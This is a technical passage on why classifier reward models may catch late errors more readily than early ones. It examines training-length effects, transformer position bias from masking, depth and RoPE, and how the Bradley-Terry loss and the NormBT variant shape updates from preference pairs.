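The average training response was 527 tokens long, so even an error in the first sentence was only about 500 tokens from the scoring token. Training on such responses trains the model to carry information about quality over a few hundred tokens, but seldom over several thousand. None of the seven sources that Liu and colleagues combined averaged more than 690 tokens per response. The longest responses in the needle test had 8,000 tokens, about 15 times the training average, so information about an early error had to travel much further than it usually did in training.

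The main reason for doubt is that Meta built the underlying language model, Llama 3.1, to handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, so it could already carry information over long distances before Skywork turned it into a reward model. To explain the effect, training on short pairs would have to weaken that ability, or at least fail to connect it to the score.

If reward models catch late errors more often, their average accuracy may also depend on response length. Suppose errors are spread evenly through the text, and a classifier catches 90% of those in the last 500 tokens and 70% of all others. Those 500 tokens are a smaller share of a longer response, so average accuracy falls as length increases. If the classifier instead did better on the last quarter of every response, the average would stay the same.

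| Response length (tokens) | Average accuracy if the last 500 tokens have the advantage | Average accuracy if the last quarter has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 75% |
| 2,000 | 75% | 75% |
| 4,000 | 72.5% | 75% |
| 8,000 | 71% | 75% |

Huang and colleagues found that the classifier's performance held up better than GPT-4o's as length increased. This fits an effect of relative depth better than an effect of fixed distance from the end, so it is weak evidence against the hypothesis. It is weak because a 9-point drop, as in the middle column, might still look stable next to a steeper decline in GPT-4o.

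An early error might also count for less because so much correct text follows it. Nikulkov gives an example from a model trained to produce a meaningful score at every token. The response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but had 10 in place of 8. The score dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered over the remaining numbers, which were correct. If an ordinary classifier's final score behaves similarly, it would have thousands of tokens to recover from an error near the start of a long response, but almost none to recover from one in the last sentence. This could happen even if the training responses were long and the pairs shared no opening text. However, the Fibonacci response is a single example from a differently trained model, and the needle test can't separate the two explanations, because an error further from the scoring token also has more correct text after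 it.

Replacing the correct text after an early error with unrelated filler of the same length would help show whether the correct text or distance reduces the penalty for the error. The penalty should be larger with filler if the correct text raises the score again, and about the same if distance is the cause. The filler would have to go into both the version with the error and the version without it, since it would lower the scores by itself.

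### Training on longer responses

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model needs long training examples to judge long responses. They built 30,000 new preference pairs, starting with instruction back-translation, which generates an instruction that an existing text could answer. They then produced responses and preference labels as they had for *Long-form RewardBench*, and divided the pairs into four groups by response length. They trained classifiers and generative models on the groups and tested both on the benchmark.

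The classifiers' accuracy barely changed with the length of the training responses, while the generative models tended to do better when trained on longer ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that classifiers can handle long responses without special training on them, and they see this as consistent with the Skywork classifier's stability in the needle test.

This result counts against the hypothesis about short training responses. If short responses taught classifiers to rely on the end of the text, and this reliance lowered their accuracy on the benchmark, the classifiers trained on the longest responses should have done better. They did not, so one or both of these assumptions are probably wrong, at least for the range of lengths in the experiment.

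The second assumption is weaker. In ordinary pairs, the better response is often better throughout, so a classifier that relied on the last few hundred tokens could still choose correctly most of the time. In Zang's masking test, a reward model's accuracy held up until about 80% of the text had been removed from the front. A classifier trained on short responses and one trained on long responses could therefore score equally well on the benchmark and still differ greatly in how often they catch an isolated error in the first paragraph.

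Huang and colleagues report only overall benchmark scores for the classifiers from the four groups. Running the needle test on these classifiers would have addressed the hypothesis directly. If the advantage for late errors shrank as training responses got longer, short training responses would be a likely cause. If it stayed the same, the cause would more likely be the transformer itself or some feature common to preference pairs of all lengths.

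Training length affected only the generative models, possibly because of how they receive their input. A classifier reads one response at a time, whereas a generative model choosing among four responses of 2,000 tokens each has to read more than 8,000 tokens at once. Generative models trained on the shortest group may have had little practice with inputs that long. The underlying language model also made a large difference, with generative reward models based on Qwen clearly outperforming those based on Llama after training on the same data.

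## How the transformer itself favours some positions

Every classifier reward model starts out as a language model, so it may favour some positions before it is trained on any preference pairs. Part of this tendency comes from the architecture and exists even when the weights are random, and part comes from pretraining on next-word prediction. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces position bias to two components of the transformer, the causal mask and the position encoding. The other operations treat a token's vector the same way wherever the token is.

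### Direct and indirect routes

The attention mask lets the scoring token attend directly to every earlier token in every layer, so the token can attend to an error in the first sentence as directly as to one in the last.

The causal mask prevents a token's hidden state from reflecting any text after that token. If an essay first names Lyon as the capital of France and later names Paris, only the hidden states from "Paris" onwards can reflect the contradiction, even though "Lyon" is the error.

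Stacked layers add indirect routes to the last token, and earlier tokens have more of them. In a text of four tokens, information from token 1 can reach token 4 in two layers by four routes. The first layer can leave it at token 1 or move it to token 2, 3 or 4, and the second layer then carries it to token 4. Information from token 3 has only two routes, through token 3 or token 4.

Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. In the first layer, tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 give token 1 weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. In the second layer, token 4 gives each of these four tokens a weight of 1/4. Token 1's share of token 4's final hidden state is therefore 1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.52, while token 3's share is 1/4 × (1/3 + 1/4) = 0.15.

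In real transformers, residual connections and position encodings also change these shares. A residual connection adds each layer's output to the token's hidden state instead of replacing it. The table assumes that half of every new hidden state comes from the old one. A position encoding can reduce attention to more distant tokens, and some rows of the table assume that the attention weight halves with each token of distance.

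| Assumptions | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 (scoring token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, even attention | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers, even attention | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, even attention, residual connections | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| One layer, halving attention | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Two layers, halving attention | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
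| Two layers, halving attention, residual connections | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Adding layers to a transformer shifts influence towards the start of the text, while attention that weakens with distance shifts it towards the end. For example, suppose each token in a four-token text attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and the attention weight halves with each step back. Token 1's share of the influence on the last token's output is then 0.07 after one layer and 0.18 after two.

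Residual connections mainly favour the scoring token itself. In a classifier reward model, that token is usually an end marker, which is the same for every response and so cannot help distinguish two responses. Among the other three tokens, attention with residual connections still favours token 1, and only distance decay favours token 3.

### The theory of masking and depth

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of the depth effect for attention-only networks. If the query, key and value weights stay within certain bounds, the first token's share approaches 1 for any text as layers are added.

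They also analysed attention that decays exponentially with distance. After t layers, the influence of a token x positions before the last one is roughly proportional to

C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

Here the binomial coefficient C(t + x, x) counts the indirect routes, and m is the strength of the decay. The number of routes grows with distance while the exponential factor shrinks, so influence peaks about t/(e^m − 1) tokens from the end. If attention halves with every token, the peak in a 32-layer model is about 30 tokens from the end. If it halves every 100 tokens, the peak is about 4,500 tokens from the end, which is in the first half of an 8,000-token response. The same mechanism can favour late or early text, depending on how strong the decay is.

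Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small attention-only networks that had to find a matching item in a list of eight. When the position of the match was random during training, deeper networks favoured earlier items more strongly, and distance decay partly offset this. In another experiment, the match was always at the start or end of the training lists. Networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends and did worse when the match was in the middle, while networks with only a causal mask learned to favour the start. Training data can therefore teach a preference for late text, but in this experiment it did so only when the network had a position encoding.

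The theorem leaves out residual connections, and trained language models do not concentrate nearly all influence on the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds residual connections, using strengths measured in each layer of ten trained models. To match a gradient-based measurement of each position's influence, the predicted influence would have to move by an average of 9% of the text's length, compared with 62% for the attention-only theory. The profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at both ends than in the middle. Because the strengths came from trained models, the close fit doesn't show how much of the pattern is due to the architecture and how much to pretraining.

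Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, isolated the architecture by using random weights. For a long text and H layers of even attention without residual connections, he derived the influence at relative depth x:

ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

With two layers, a token one tenth of the way through the text has about 22 times the influence of a token nine tenths of the way through. With three layers, the ratio is about 480. Residual connections make this decline in influence less steep and add a separate spike in influence at the last token.

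Chowdhury then measured how strongly small changes at each position affected the last hidden state of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model reading 2,048 tokens. The effect was U-shaped across positions and closely matched his theory. The largest effect was about 100 times the smallest in the untrained model and about 1,000 times in the pretrained version.

Pretraining also extended the late advantage to the last 10–15% of the text, or roughly 200 to 300 tokens. In the untrained network, only the last token had this advantage, and in a reward model that token would be the end marker. A reward model that inherited the pretrained pattern could be more sensitive to errors in a closing paragraph.

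But the U-shape would also make errors near the start easier to catch than errors in the middle. Huang and colleagues reported no such advantage for the Skywork classifier, so the U-shape explains at most half of their result. Chowdhury also cautions that his measure of influence does not measure retrieval accuracy. An error can change the final hidden state a lot without changing it in the direction the linear layer uses for the score.

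The U-shape is not inevitable either. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) shows that neither the mask nor residual connections alone force it. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) reports that in trained models predicting the next word of short texts, the preference for recent words grew from layer to layer, while a slight preference for early words faded. This does not contradict Wu and colleagues, because they compared whole networks of different depths, whereas Rahimi and colleagues compared layers within a network. Still, a trained model can use its depth in a way that the theory of random or attention-only networks does not predict.

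### Rotary position encoding

Most current open language models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The match score between a query and a key depends on the angles between their arrows, so after rotation the score also depends on the distance between the two tokens. Some pairs rotate quickly and others very slowly.

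Suppose a query vector and a key vector point in the same direction before rotation and have a match score of 5. If they rotate by 1/10,000 of a radian per token, a distance of 8,000 tokens puts them 0.8 radians apart and lowers the score to 5 × cos(0.8) ≈ 3.5. After the softmax, the distant token gets about 22% of the weight of an equally relevant token nearby.

Training can also produce the opposite effect. If the two arrows start 0.8 radians apart, the rotation can align them at a distance of 8,000 tokens, which gives the distant token more weight. *LLM Biases* (2026) therefore concludes that RoPE can cause position bias but need not favour either recent or early tokens. In Chowdhury's untrained network, removing RoPE made almost no difference, because rotating randomly oriented arrows leaves them randomly oriented.

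In trained models, RoPE seems to favour nearby text. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. They blocked attention between the documents but left RoPE in place. Accuracy mostly fell more when the answer was in an early document, and the accuracy that remained was generally higher when it was in a late one. They infer that causal attention favours distant text and RoPE favours nearby text. However, the model was not trained with attention between documents blocked, so some of the change may reflect the unfamiliar setup.

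How quickly the arrows rotate depends on a setting called the base. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) lists a base of 10,000 for Llama 2 and 500,000 for Llama 3.1, the model Skywork built its classifier on. With the larger base, the slowest pair rotates by no more than about 0.02 radians over 8,000 tokens, which lowers its contribution to a match score by about 0.02%. Some components of Llama 3.1 can therefore match tokens across the longest responses in the needle test with almost no loss, so RoPE alone is a weak explanation for the classifier's trouble with early errors.

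Bayram's experiments suggest that language models do rely on these slow components. He studied retrieval heads, the small set of attention heads that copy information from far back in the text. He hid a random passphrase in long passages from books and counted the heads that focused on it when the model had to repeat it:

| Model | RoPE base | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10,000 | 42 |
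| Llama 3.1 8B | 500,000 | 47 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 500,000 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 |

Models with a higher base did not have fewer retrieval heads, though the models also differ in training data and design. Switching off all 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect. Bayram also set 32 of the 128 dimensions in the retrieval heads to zero. Accuracy fell to 18% when he chose the slowest-rotating dimensions, but only to 98% when he chose dimensions at random.

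These heads could help test whether training on short responses weakens a reward model's ability to use distant text. If it does, the retrieval heads of Llama 3.1 should work less well in the Skywork classifier than in the original model. Bayram did not test reward models.

### Position information in hidden states

RoPE encodes only the distance between tokens, but a token's hidden state also contains information about its approximate distance from the start of the text. The causal mask alone makes the hidden states of the first and thousandth tokens differ, because the first can attend only to itself while the thousandth can attend to a thousand positions. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) attributes this position information partly to the mask and partly to what the hidden states carry from layer to layer.

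Yu and colleagues located some of the position effect in individual channels, which are single numbers within the hidden state. They averaged the hidden states of several models over 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens and found channels whose values rose or fell steadily with position. Such channels also appeared in models without a position encoding.

To test whether this information affects retrieval, they changed the mask in layers 2 to 8 of Mistral-7B so that the key-value pair containing the answer could attend only to itself. This made its hidden states resemble those of a pair at the start of the list. In layers 15 to 20, where the mask was unchanged, the model attended more to the pair. Retrieval improved at every position, and attention to pairs in the middle rose almost to the level for pairs at the start. Giving the pair the position encoding of the last pair helped much less.

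Changing the mask also kept the rest of the list out of the pair's hidden states, which might have made the answer easier to find for reasons unrelated to position. In a second experiment, which addresses this objection, Yu and colleagues subtracted a fixed value from one position channel at a given pair, and attention to that pair rose sharply. Rescaling a single channel improved results on a lost-in-the-middle benchmark by up to 15.2%.

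A reward model built on such a language model starts with hidden states that indicate whether a token is early or late. Preference training could strengthen or weaken the effect of this positional information on attention. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the information mostly favoured the beginning of the text, so a reward model that favours the end would have to use it differently or override it.

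### Does the causal mask explain a focus on late text?

Zang gives a simpler architectural explanation for why reward models focus on late text. He argues that causal attention is "forward-decaying" and "inherently prevents interaction with preceding tokens". This gets the direction of the mask wrong, because the mask blocks attention to later tokens, not preceding ones. The scoring token can therefore still attend to all of the text.

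The mask prevents early tokens from using later context, as in the example of Lyon and Paris. This may be a disadvantage for reward models, but it doesn't make attention from the scoring token decay with distance. In Wu and colleagues' theory, the mask shifts influence towards the start.

Zang's own data are also evidence against the mask being the main cause. Attention rose abruptly in the late segments when his reward model chose the wrong response, but grew fairly steadily when it chose the right one. The mask was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Zang may still be right that some reward models focus too much on late text, but the cause would have to be something else, such as pretraining, RoPE as the trained model uses it, or the preference data.

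### Separating inherited from learned effects

An error-insertion test before and after training the whole model on preference data could show whether a reward model inherits its position effect from the language model. Researchers would first freeze the language model, train only a linear layer on its final hidden states using ordinary preference pairs, and measure the score gap D(p) for errors at different positions. They would then train the whole model on the same pairs and repeat the test with the same responses.

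Suppose that before full training, an early error lowers the score by 0.2 and a late one by 0.4, with each model's scores divided by their spread. If the drops after full training are 0.5 and 1.0, the model has become more sensitive to errors everywhere, but late errors still count twice as much, which points to an inherited effect. If the drops are instead 0.3 for both errors before full training, and 0.3 for the early error and 0.9 for the late one afterwards, full training has created the difference.

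The linear layer complicates this comparison because it also learns from preference pairs. The frozen model's final hidden state might contain equally good information about early and late errors, while the layer learns to use only the information about late ones. To check, the researcher could train a second linear layer on pairs with errors spread evenly over all positions. If the second layer catches early errors that the first one misses, the final hidden state does contain information about them, and the first layer did not learn to use it from the ordinary pairs.

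No one appears to have published such a test for position. Two studies of other biases compare reward models with the language models behind them, with differing results. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) examined how phrases added to the start of a prompt affect preferences. The original language models had different patterns of preferences, but these became similar after reward training, which suggests that this bias came mainly from the training.

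*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found more lasting differences. Reward models built on Llama initially scored words related to agency, such as individual achievement, and communion, such as connection with others, differently from those built on Gemma. Enough preference data reduced some of these differences. But reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 preference pairs, more than the roughly 77,000 used to train Skywork's classifier. A position effect inherited from Llama 3.1 could therefore have survived Skywork's training, unless preference data changes how a model uses position more easily than it changes how it scores words.

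## What the pairwise loss learns from the difference between two responses

Preference training can change how a reward model treats early and late text only through the updates from individual pairs of responses. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each update depends on the gap between the two responses' scores, so anything that adds the same amount to both has no effect. The size of the update also depends on how differently the model represents the two responses.

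### Terms that cancel

Write x for the prompt and y for a response, and split the score into a part that depends only on the prompt and a part that depends on both:

r(x, y) = b(x) + g(x, y)

If y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one, the gap between their scores is

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = g(x, y⁺) − g(x, y⁻)

The term b(x) drops out of the difference, so a model could add 10 points to every answer to a question about France and subtract 10 from every answer to a question about Italy without changing its loss on any pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this for pairs and for longer rankings, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states the same result for pairs. Preference pairs therefore can't determine what b(x) should be, although b(x) may drift during training because it depends on the same parameters as g.

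The drift does little harm in reinforcement learning, because adding the same bonus to every answer to a prompt doesn't favor any one of them. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that two reward functions that differ only in b(x) lead to the same optimal language model.

A constant added to every score for a prompt does matter when developers combine several reward models, as *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out. Suppose three models agree on the quality of every answer but add 5, 0 and −5 points for a certain prompt. The third model's score is then the lowest of the three for every answer to that prompt. To address this, the paper adds a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. If the two scores differ by 2, for example, the loss is lower for 1 and −1 than for 11 and 9.

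The same cancellation applies to an opening that both responses share. Suppose two essays on France both name Lyon as the capital in their first sentence and differ only in their conclusions. Any penalty that depends only on the prompt and that first sentence lowers both scores equally, so the model can't learn the penalty from this pair. It can learn only which conclusion is better after such an opening. To learn the penalty, the model needs pairs in which only one response makes the mistake.

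Cancellation alone doesn't favour late text, though. If both essays end with the same sentence, any points that depend only on that sentence also cancel. Huang and colleagues' explanation therefore works only if the training responses share more text at the start than at the end.

### How the shared prefix still affects the loss

The causal mask makes the hidden states of a shared prefix identical in both runs of the model, but a shared conclusion can have different hidden states because its tokens attend to different earlier text.

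Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, used this property to save computation when training language models directly on preference pairs. They placed the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response in a single sequence, so the model processed the prompt once instead of twice. An extra mask kept the rejected response from attending to the chosen one. Training ran 1.1 to 1.5 times faster on common datasets and converged as before.

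Let P stand for the hidden states of the shared prefix, and s⁺ and s⁻ for the text that follows it in the two responses. The final hidden state is some function F of the prefix states and the remaining text. With w for the weights of the linear layer, the gap is

d = w · [F(P, s⁺) − F(P, s⁻)]

The prefix affects the gap only to the extent that it changes the two continuations' scores by different amounts. As a toy example, suppose the score is 2P + P × s, where P is 1 for a question about the capital of France and −1 for one about Italy, and s is 1 for "Paris" and −1 for "Rome". For the French question, "Paris" scores 2 + 1 = 3 and "Rome" scores 2 − 1 = 1.

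The term 2P cancels in the gap, but the product P × s, which checks the answer against the question, does not. Because the gap still depends on P, training can adjust how the model processes the prompt. Identical prefix states therefore don't imply that a reward model learns to ignore the prompt.

An experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) confirms that pairs can teach this kind of check. Each prompt described a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, and each response listed the points in some order. The chosen response traced a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route along the lines that visits every point once, and the rejected response did not. Whether an order is correct depends on the graph in the prompt, yet a classifier reward model with 1 billion parameters ranked 98.0% of the test pairs correctly.

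*RMGAP* (2026) provides evidence from ordinary language. It used language models to write a separate prompt to suit each of four responses in different styles. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery went with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one went with a request for a talk to teenagers. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time, so it would pick the right one for only one prompt in four, or get half of the comparisons right if the test compared responses two at a time. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.7%, and two of its successors reached 68.0% and 70.0%. These models clearly use the prompt, though often not well.

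### Two pairs with the same loss

Two pairs can have the same loss and still teach a model very different amounts. The linear layer shows this most simply. Because the gap is d = w · (h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the final hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, one step of training on a pair changes the layer's weights by

learning rate × (1 − σ(d)) × (h⁺ − h⁻)

Suppose one pair consists of two separately written essays that differ from the first word onward. In the other pair, the essays are identical except for one late sentence, which names Paris as the capital in one and Lyon in the other. The table uses invented final hidden states of two numbers each, a learning rate of 0.1, and a linear layer whose weights are still zero.

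| | Essays that differ from the first word | Copies that differ in one late sentence |
|---|---|---|
| h⁺ − h⁻ | (3, 4) | (0.4, −0.3) |
| Representation distance (length of h⁺ − h⁻) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Gap and loss before training | 0 and 0.69 | 0 and 0.69 |
| Change in the weights | (0.15, 0.20) | (0.020, −0.015) |
| Gap after training on this pair | 1.25 | 0.0125 |

The representation distance differs by a factor of 10, but the resulting gap differs by a factor of 100, because the distance determines both how far the weights move and how much a given movement of the weights changes the gap.

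Repeated training would reduce the imbalance somewhat. When the gap between the separately written essays reaches 1.25, their factor 1 − σ(d) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.22, while the factor for the two copies is still almost 0.5, so updates from the essays shrink much faster. But developers often go through the training pairs only once, as Xie and colleagues did in their experiments.

Training on one pair can also widen the gap in another. That doesn't happen in this example, where training on the separate essays changes the gap between the copies by 0.15 × 0.4 − 0.20 × 0.3 = 0. If the copies instead differed by (0.3, 0.4), in the same direction as the essays, the same update would give them a gap of 0.125, ten times the gap produced by training on the copies themselves.

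Razin and colleagues derived the general rule for a frozen language model with a trainable linear layer. For a small learning rate, training on one pair changes the score of any other response in proportion to the inner product of that response's final hidden state with h⁺ − h⁻. Applying the rule to both copies in an error-insertion test and subtracting gives the change in the score gap D(p):

change in D(p) = learning rate × (1 − σ(d)) × (h_correct(p) − h_error(p)) · (h⁺ − h⁻)

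A pair in which one response has an error in its last paragraph can thus teach a model to penalise errors in the first paragraph, if the model represents the two errors in similar directions. If the directions are unrelated, the penalty doesn't extend to the earlier error.

Such transfer does occur between different wordings. Razin and colleagues trained classifier reward models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. The classifiers also ranked paraphrases of these responses perfectly. The experiment didn't test errors at different positions, where transfer may be weaker.

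### What sets the size of an update

Xie and colleagues extended this reasoning from the linear layer to the whole model. They measured the size of an update by the length of the gradient, the vector that contains the rate of change of the loss with respect to each parameter. For the linear layer, this length is exactly

|σ(d) − 1| × ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

The factor |σ(d) − 1| measures prediction error. It is close to 1 when the model scores the wrong response much higher, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and close to 0 when the model scores the right response much higher. The other factor is the representation distance, so a pair with a large error can still produce a small update when that distance is small.

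Suppose the model ranks the two copies of the essay wrongly, with a gap of −1, and the separately written essays correctly, with a gap of 1. The gradient lengths are 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.37 for the copies and 0.27 × 5 = 1.34 for the essays, so the pair the model already ranks correctly changes the linear layer almost four times as much.

The language model beneath the linear layer is harder to analyse, because each parameter can affect the final hidden states in complicated ways. Let J⁺ and J⁻ contain the rates at which the two final hidden states change with each parameter. The gradient for the language model then has length |σ(d) − 1| × ‖(J⁺ − J⁻)ᵀw‖. Xie and colleagues assumed that J⁺ and J⁻ are similar whenever the final hidden states are similar:

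‖J⁺ − J⁻‖ ≤ L × ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

Here L is a constant that describes how smoothly the model behaves. Combining the two parts gives a limit for the whole model:

‖gradient‖ ≤ |σ(d) − 1| × k × ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖, where k = √(1 + (L‖w‖)²)

This is an upper limit, so a large representation distance allows a large update in the language model but doesn't guarantee one. The limit also depends on the smoothness assumption, which can fail in a case that matters for position effects. Suppose the final hidden state is a single number, a × z, where z is 1 if the opening sentence is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and the parameter a sets how strongly the model uses that sentence. If a is zero, the model ignores the sentence and the representation distance is zero. But a small increase in a would raise one final state and lower the other, so J⁺ − J⁻ is 2. With a nonzero w, the pair can teach the model to start using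 the sentence, even though the formula predicts no update.

The assumption seems to work reasonably well for ordinary pairs. Xie and colleagues measured the correlation between the representation distance and the full sensitivity of the gap to all parameters. It was 0.93 for Gemma. For Llama, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 after some training. The weaker initial correlation suggests that the formula is less reliable when a language model is just becoming a reward model.

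### Update sizes in preference data

To separate the effects of prediction error and representation distance, Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly equal score gaps, and therefore nearly equal prediction errors. Within each group, pairs with a larger representation distance had larger gradients, which differences in error can't explain.

They also compared the four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning) of RewardBench, a standard test set of preference pairs. Reasoning pairs had the smallest average gradient and the smallest representation distance, while the responses in Chat and Safety pairs were much further apart.

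Many Reasoning pairs consist of two nearly identical programs. In one pair, the task is to return the largest prime factor of a number n that is not itself prime. The correct program goes through the possible divisors j and tests whether each one is prime. The rejected program tests n instead, which is never prime, so the program always returns 1. The two texts differ in a single letter, so their final hidden states are close together.

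Two responses may have similar representations because they are about equally good. The label is then mostly noise, and a small update is appropriate. The loss treats such a pair the same way as the two programs if both pairs have the same score gap and representation distance.

### NormBT

Xie and colleagues proposed a modified loss, NormBT, that gives close pairs more weight and distant pairs less. It multiplies the ordinary loss of each pair by

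m = μ / (‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ + ε)

Here μ is a running average of the representation distance, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. After each batch, μ becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the average distance in the batch. Training treats m as a fixed number, so the model can't lower its loss by pushing the two hidden states apart to shrink m.

In the example with the essays, the distances are 5 and 0.5, with an average of 2.75. If μ equals this average, the weights are 0.55 for the separate essays and 5.5 for the two copies. At equal scores, the gradient of the linear layer then has length 1.375 for both pairs, instead of 2.5 and 0.25. Both pairs now move the layer's parameters equally far, but one step still raises the score gap by 0.69 for the essays and 0.069 for the copies. The ratio between these increases falls from 100 to 10.

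The experiments used two base models, gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and two datasets. One was a random sample of 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a mixture of public preference data. The other was the second version of Skywork's collection, also used for the classifier in the needle test. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs ranked correctly. The figure for the other three categories is the average of their published scores.

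| Base model and training data | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Other categories, ordinary loss | Other categories, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 75.41 | 80.71 | 71.19 | 71.19 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 71.70 | 76.93 | 75.70 | 76.97 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 77.46 | 80.71 | 79.02 | 79.92 |
| Llama, Skywork | 67.05 | 74.60 | 84.73 | 83.77 |

Reasoning accuracy rose by 3.25 to 7.55 percentage points, or 5.3 points on average. The other categories changed by about one point or less in either direction, as one would expect if NormBT mainly helps with close pairs. Xie and colleagues also found that, among pairs on which the ordinary and NormBT versions of Gemma disagreed, NormBT's advantage was largest where the representation distance was small.

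Repeating the comparison with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback gave a gain on Reasoning of 5.16 points, with an uncertainty of 2.13, so the effect is probably real but its size varies from run to run. The other three categories gained at most about half a point.

The alternatives to NormBT tested on Unified-Feedback mostly change the prediction-error factor and leave the distance unchanged. One requires a larger score gap when the two responses have very different ratings, one multiplies the loss by the difference in ratings, and one treats all labels as slightly uncertain. Multiplying by the rating difference worked best of these on Reasoning, with 78.09% for Gemma and 72.81% for Llama, but NormBT did better with both models.

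They also compared NormBT with a method from *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, which pulls the sum of all scores in a batch towards zero. That paper attributes reward models' poor performance on unfamiliar inputs to too much variation in the lengths of their hidden states. The method keeps scores from becoming extreme but doesn't rebalance close and distant pairs. Gemma reached only 74.40% on Reasoning with it, compared with 77.96% when they limited the length of unusually large gradients instead.

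NormBT's performance depends on its running average and on measuring distance between the last tokens' hidden states. Without the running average, Gemma's Reasoning accuracy fell to 65.04%, well below its accuracy with the ordinary loss. Representation distances shift a lot during training, so dividing by the raw distance also changes the overall size of the updates. Measuring distance between the averages of all tokens' hidden states instead gave 70.97%. This fits the derivation, because the linear layer receives only the last token's state.

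The benefit extended beyond RewardBench. For one pair of models, accuracy rose from 57.87% to 58.98% on RM-Bench, which contains many subtle comparisons, and from 30.08% to 34.17% on RewardBench 2. NormBT models also picked better responses from sets of up to 402 candidates, as judged by a larger reward model. Xie and colleagues warn that the method could amplify noise in datasets with many near-duplicate pairs. They did not use the reward models to train a language model with reinforcement learning.

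### Consequences for early and late errors

When two responses differ in one small but decisive error, the pair tends to produce a small update, regardless of where the error is. The update is probably even smaller when the responses are long. If the scoring token spread its attention evenly, a 20-token sentence would supply 4% of what the token gathers from a 500-token response in one attention step, but only 0.25% from an 8,000-token response, whether the sentence came first or last.

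Xie and colleagues did not vary the position of errors, so their results don't show whether early errors produce smaller updates than late ones. But their formula makes it harder to argue that pairs with shared openings teach a model to focus on late text. Such pairs have less text in which to differ, so they probably tend to lie closer together than pairs that differ from the first word. If so, the formula implies that they have relatively little influence on training.

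Even for errors of the same size, position could still affect the distance between the two responses' representations. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that when two sequences differ only in that one repeats the last token once more, their final hidden states become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer, assuming that position information fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the states for two strings of ones became almost indistinguishable at the computer's numerical precision after about 50 digits. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the same problem, in which the earlier tokens drown out the last one.

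This would make late differences harder to learn from, which is the opposite of a tilt towards late text. But strings of ones are an extreme case, because ordinary prose is more varied than even varied digits. Barbero and colleagues found that the states stayed apart for longer when the digits varied, and that commas after every third digit also helped.

Studies of text-embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors for search, also found larger effects for early text. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) reports how a document's vector changed after irrelevant text equal to 20% of the document was inserted. In models with rotary position encoding, the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after was 0.819 for insertions at the start and 0.968 for insertions at the end (1 means the same direction). For vectors of length 1, these values correspond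 to distances of 0.60 and 0.25. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) similarly found that the vector for a full text was usually closest to the vector for its beginning.

If reward models behaved like embedding models, early differences would produce larger updates than late ones. They may not, because many embedding models have no causal mask and are trained for a different purpose. In Chowdhury's measurements on a pretrained Qwen2 model, small changes in the last 10–15% of the text had a large effect on the last hidden state, which partly suggests the opposite.

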